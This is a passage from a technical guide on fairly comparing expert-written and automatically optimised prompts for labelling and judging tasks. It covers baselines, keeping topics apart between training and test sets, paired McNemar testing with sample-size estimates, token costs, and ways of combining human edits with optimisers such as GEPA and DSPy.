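*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, includes a case study in which an expert and an optimiser used the same labels. The task was labelling rather than judging, and the prompt had to detect "entrapment", a feeling of having no way out that can precede a suicidal crisis, in forum posts. An experienced prompt engineer spent about 20 hours developing a prompt with 121 labelled posts, over 47 recorded steps. DSPy then optimised a prompt on the same posts in 16 iterations, mainly by choosing worked examples. On 100 test posts, the best DSPy prompt reached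 an F1 of 0.548, well above the scores of the engineer's prompts.

But the engineer used GPT-4-32K, while DSPy used a different version of GPT-4, which may explain part of the gap. He also knew little about the subject. He told the model to count only explicit statements of entrapment, although clinical experts later pointed out that people often express it indirectly. A fair comparison needs a prompt writer who understands what the labels mean.

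A person's budget is measured in hours and an optimiser's in model calls, so the shop can't make them equal, but it can report both or convert them to money. It should also say whether the person may use a language model to draft changes, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did. If reviewers wrote down reasons for their labels, the shop should give them to both the person and the optimiser.

An experiment that starts the optimiser from a one-line prompt tests whether it can replace the expert. To test whether it can add to the expert's work, the optimiser has to start from the expert's finished prompt. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports the first kind of test, on question answering and mathematics. It compares a one-line prompt, a hand-written prompt, GEPA, and SkillOpt, an optimiser that adds a document of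 advice to the prompt.

| Test score (%) | One-line prompt | Hand-written prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| Question answering, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

On mathematics, GEPA beat the one-line prompt by 5.6 points with DeepSeek and 7.6 with Qwen, but it beat the hand-written prompt by only 3.6 points with each model. On question answering, the hand-written prompt did worse than the one-line prompt, so it was a poor baseline there.

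The hand-written prompt was also at a disadvantage. The researchers wrote it following standard prompting practice and used it without revision, while GEPA had 250 labelled examples to learn from. In an earlier pilot, they started both optimisers from a hand-tuned prompt, and neither found an improvement. They then switched to one-line starting prompts to leave more room for change.

### Keeping topics apart

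If replies about the used kettle appear in both the training and test sets, a prompt can score well by including a rule about kettles. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, from October 2026, shows how to prevent this. The study used GEPA to optimise the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. It did not optimise a judge, although LLM judges supplied most of the scores. A report with a wrong answer scored zero, and any other report scored up to 1, depending on the quality of its citations.

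The researchers kept all questions about the same group of articles in the same set. This gave 24 training tasks on 12 topics, 24 validation tasks on another 12, and 500 test tasks on 254 more. They ran the whole optimisation three times.

| Run | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 |

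About half of the average validation gain transferred to new topics, and the test gain was statistically significant in every run. In the first run, the average score rose on 166 of the test topics and fell on 80, so the gain did not come from just a few topics.

Nearly half of the winning prompt in that run was training questions with their answers. To check whether these inflated the score, *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* also tested the prompt on 96 new questions about the training topics. The gain was 0.112, compared with 0.079 on unseen topics, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance. The answers in the prompt do not seem to have helped, because the gain was smaller on the topics they covered (0.071) than on the other training topics (0.154). Even on the exact training questions, the gain was only 0.090.

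The edits that probably transferred were general rules, such as putting the answer first, citing one source per claim, and checking that the page supports the claim. GEPA seems to have found them because its feedback scored each aspect of the citations separately and gave reasons. With this feedback, the average gain on 120 new tasks was 0.075. When the researchers replaced the feedback with a single number, the optimised prompts scored 0.021 below the starting prompt. They ran each version only twice, so the exact figures are uncertain.

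Overlap between sets can be hard to spot. The public development and test sets that Kim and colleagues used for their GEPA experiment share no source papers. However, 109 of the 244 false references in their hidden test set are altered versions of papers that the public data lists as genuine. An optimiser that had used the public data might already have processed the correct versions.

### The same model and output format

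Changing the output format can affect accuracy more than optimisation does, as it did in the comparison of DSPy and AdalFlow. Providers can also update a hosted model without the experimenter's knowledge. Kim and colleagues collected some results in May 2026 and others in September, and warn that such updates can affect comparisons between them. The shop should therefore rerun the hand-written prompt alongside the optimised one instead of reusing an old score.

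Technical failures can also distort a comparison. Giummarra and colleagues tested their prompts one after another and scored timeouts as wrong answers. With Qwen on mathematics, nine of SkillOpt's 250 calls timed out, compared with one for each of the other prompts. SkillOpt's accuracy was 86.4% with the timeouts included and 89.6% without them. SkillOpt's longer prompt or a temporary server problem could have caused the timeouts. Running every prompt on one case before moving to the next would spread a temporary problem across all the prompts.

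### Repeated runs and several writers

Optimisers make random choices, so two runs can produce prompts of different quality. In the deep-research study, the best run gained 0.051 more than the worst. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) ran each optimiser only once per data set to save computation, but tested the resulting prompts several times. Repeated testing reduces the noise in one prompt's score but does not show how good a prompt another run would produce.

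The shop should report the average of its runs. If it would normally run the optimiser three times and keep the prompt with the best validation score, it can report that prompt's result instead, but it must count the cost of all three runs.

Hand-written prompts also depend on who writes them. The engineer in *The Prompt Report* accidentally pasted an email about the project into his prompt twice. His best prompt still contained both copies, and removing one lowered F1 by 0.07. Another engineer would probably have written something quite different, so a study of one person is weak evidence about hand-written prompts in general.

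### A paired test

Suppose the shop tests both finished prompts on the same 200 replies:

| | Hand-written prompt right | Hand-written prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt right | 146 | 18 | 164 |
| Optimised prompt wrong | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The optimised prompt has an accuracy of 82% and the hand-written one 78%, a gain of 4 points. McNemar's test uses only the 28 replies on which exactly one prompt is right, and the optimised prompt is right on 18 of them. If the prompts were equally good, each of these replies would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 18 or more favouring the optimised prompt would be 0.092. The optimised prompt could also have lost by this much, so the exact two-sided p-value is twice that, or about 0.19, and the shop can't rule out that the gain is due to luck.

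*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact test misses real differences more often than a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here the mid-p value is 0.14, so the conclusion is the same.

This result doesn't show that the prompts are equally good either. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −1 to 9 points. To find out how many replies it needs, the shop can use the formula

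n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − Δ²))² / Δ²,

where q is the share of replies on which exactly one prompt is right and Δ is the true gain. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With q = 0.14 and Δ = 0.04, n is about 680. Detecting a 2-point gain at the same rate of disagreement would take about 2,700 replies, while a 10-point gain would take only about 110.

How the disagreements split between the two prompts matters more than how many there are. In Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics test with Qwen, GEPA's prompt was right and the one-line prompt wrong on 22 of 250 questions, while the reverse happened on three. The p-value was 0.0002, even with only 25 disagreements.

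McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. If the shop has several replies from each conversation, it should resample whole conversations to estimate the uncertainty. The test also treats both prompts as fixed, so it doesn't measure the variation between optimiser runs or between writers. If the shop revises either prompt after seeing the result, it needs new test cases, as with an audit set.

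### Labels, hours and model calls

The computing cost of optimising a prompt can be very small. *SEPO* (2026) reports the average cost per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B on 14 tasks, none of which involved judging. The seed prompts had an average accuracy of 49.1%.

| Optimiser | Accuracy (%) | Tokens used (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 54.4 | 10.0 | $1.66 |
| MIPROv2 | 54.6 | 6.1 | $0.89 |
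| GEPA | 58.8 | 4.1 | $0.18 |
| SEPO | 61.9 | 2.9 | $0.17 |

Optimisation takes more compute with larger models and longer tasks. The deep-research search took 240 runs of the agent and about 40 million tokens. Larger data sets also increase the number of model calls. In *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026), TextGrad averaged about 2,400 calls on ordinary tasks but 31,400 on the larger GSM8K data set.

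Using more tokens for optimisation doesn't always lead to a better prompt. When Kleinkop and colleagues optimised their Gemma judge with SIMBA, the medium version used about 18.7 million tokens and reached a mean absolute error of 0.5. The large version used 26.3 million tokens and did no better.

The 20 hours of expert work in *The Prompt Report* would cost far more than the optimisation runs in the *SEPO* table. But both approaches also need labels, and labelling can cost as much as writing the prompt. If a reviewer takes two minutes per reply, labelling the 680 test cases would take nearly 23 hours.

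A longer prompt also adds to the cost of every later call. With Qwen on mathematics, GEPA's prompt increased the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. The answers became shorter, but total tokens per question still rose by 63%. The hand-written prompt used the fewest tokens overall. The optimised deep-research prompts raised token use by about 32% per question, although that estimate comes from only six questions. For a judge that checks millions of replies, the extra tokens could easily cost more than the optimisation did.

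### Combining the two approaches

**Starting from an expert's prompt.** Optimisers improved on the detailed hand-written prompts in the HelpSteer2 and citation experiments, but not on the hand-tuned prompt in Giummarra and colleagues' pilot.

A person can also add material after the optimiser has finished. Itoku and colleagues added ten examples with annotators' written reasons to an optimised instruction. F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.52 with Claude 3 Haiku and from 0.73 to 0.79 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this gain may come from the examples themselves rather than the written reasons. *The Prompt Report* likewise concludes that DSPy's prompt worked best after a person had revised it slightly.

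An optimiser given very few examples may not improve a hand-written prompt. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people wrote prompts for labelling text, and the researchers gave DSPy about ten examples from each person. None of the four DSPy methods they tried consistently improved accuracy.

The shop might want to freeze sections of the prompt that must not change, such as the rule "Reject any reply that asks for a card number." Acharya and colleagues tested this kind of protection on a prompt for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They added seven fixed requirements, one of which told the model to refer any text containing "film" or "movie" for further review. Following that rule, which applied to 26% of cases, lowered the score because the optimiser was rewarded only for accuracy.

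When the optimiser could edit the rule, accuracy was about 10 points higher than with the rule frozen, but the score on a measure that included the requirements was about 17 points lower. Adding "do not edit" to the prompt didn't protect the rule. Freezing the rule kept its wording, but the model followed it in only 66.8% of cases, down from 96.5% with the original prompt, presumably because new text elsewhere in the prompt had weakened it. The shop would therefore need separate test cases for each frozen rule.

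Kleinkop and colleagues tried a related restriction on judges with their Rubric Synthesis method, which rewrites only the prompt's scoring rubric. They compared 23 optimiser settings on two judges. Only the small and medium versions of Rubric Synthesis were efficient on both, meaning that no other setting had a lower error for the same or fewer tokens. The researchers didn't test the same method with the whole prompt open to editing, so the restriction may not explain the result.

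*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) tested having a person review each edit to a prompt. Sixteen people built filters for YouTube comments, and each labelled 200 comments according to their own idea of, for example, political hate speech. In one condition, they spent three rounds choosing which mistakes to fix and which suggested edits to accept. In the other, ProTeGi ran for three rounds from the same starting prompt with a similar search budget.

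The reviewed prompts had an average accuracy of 63.8% on each person's 100 test comments, and the automatic ones had 63.0%. The difference was not significant. All 16 people preferred to choose the edits themselves, though they found it mentally demanding. They also thought their own version had improved the filter more, but Wang and colleagues say the participants' effort may have influenced this opinion.

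Reviewing the edits also gave people a chance to correct their labels. One participant relabelled several comments after realising that the filter should not have caught them, whereas ProTeGi kept optimising for the original labels.
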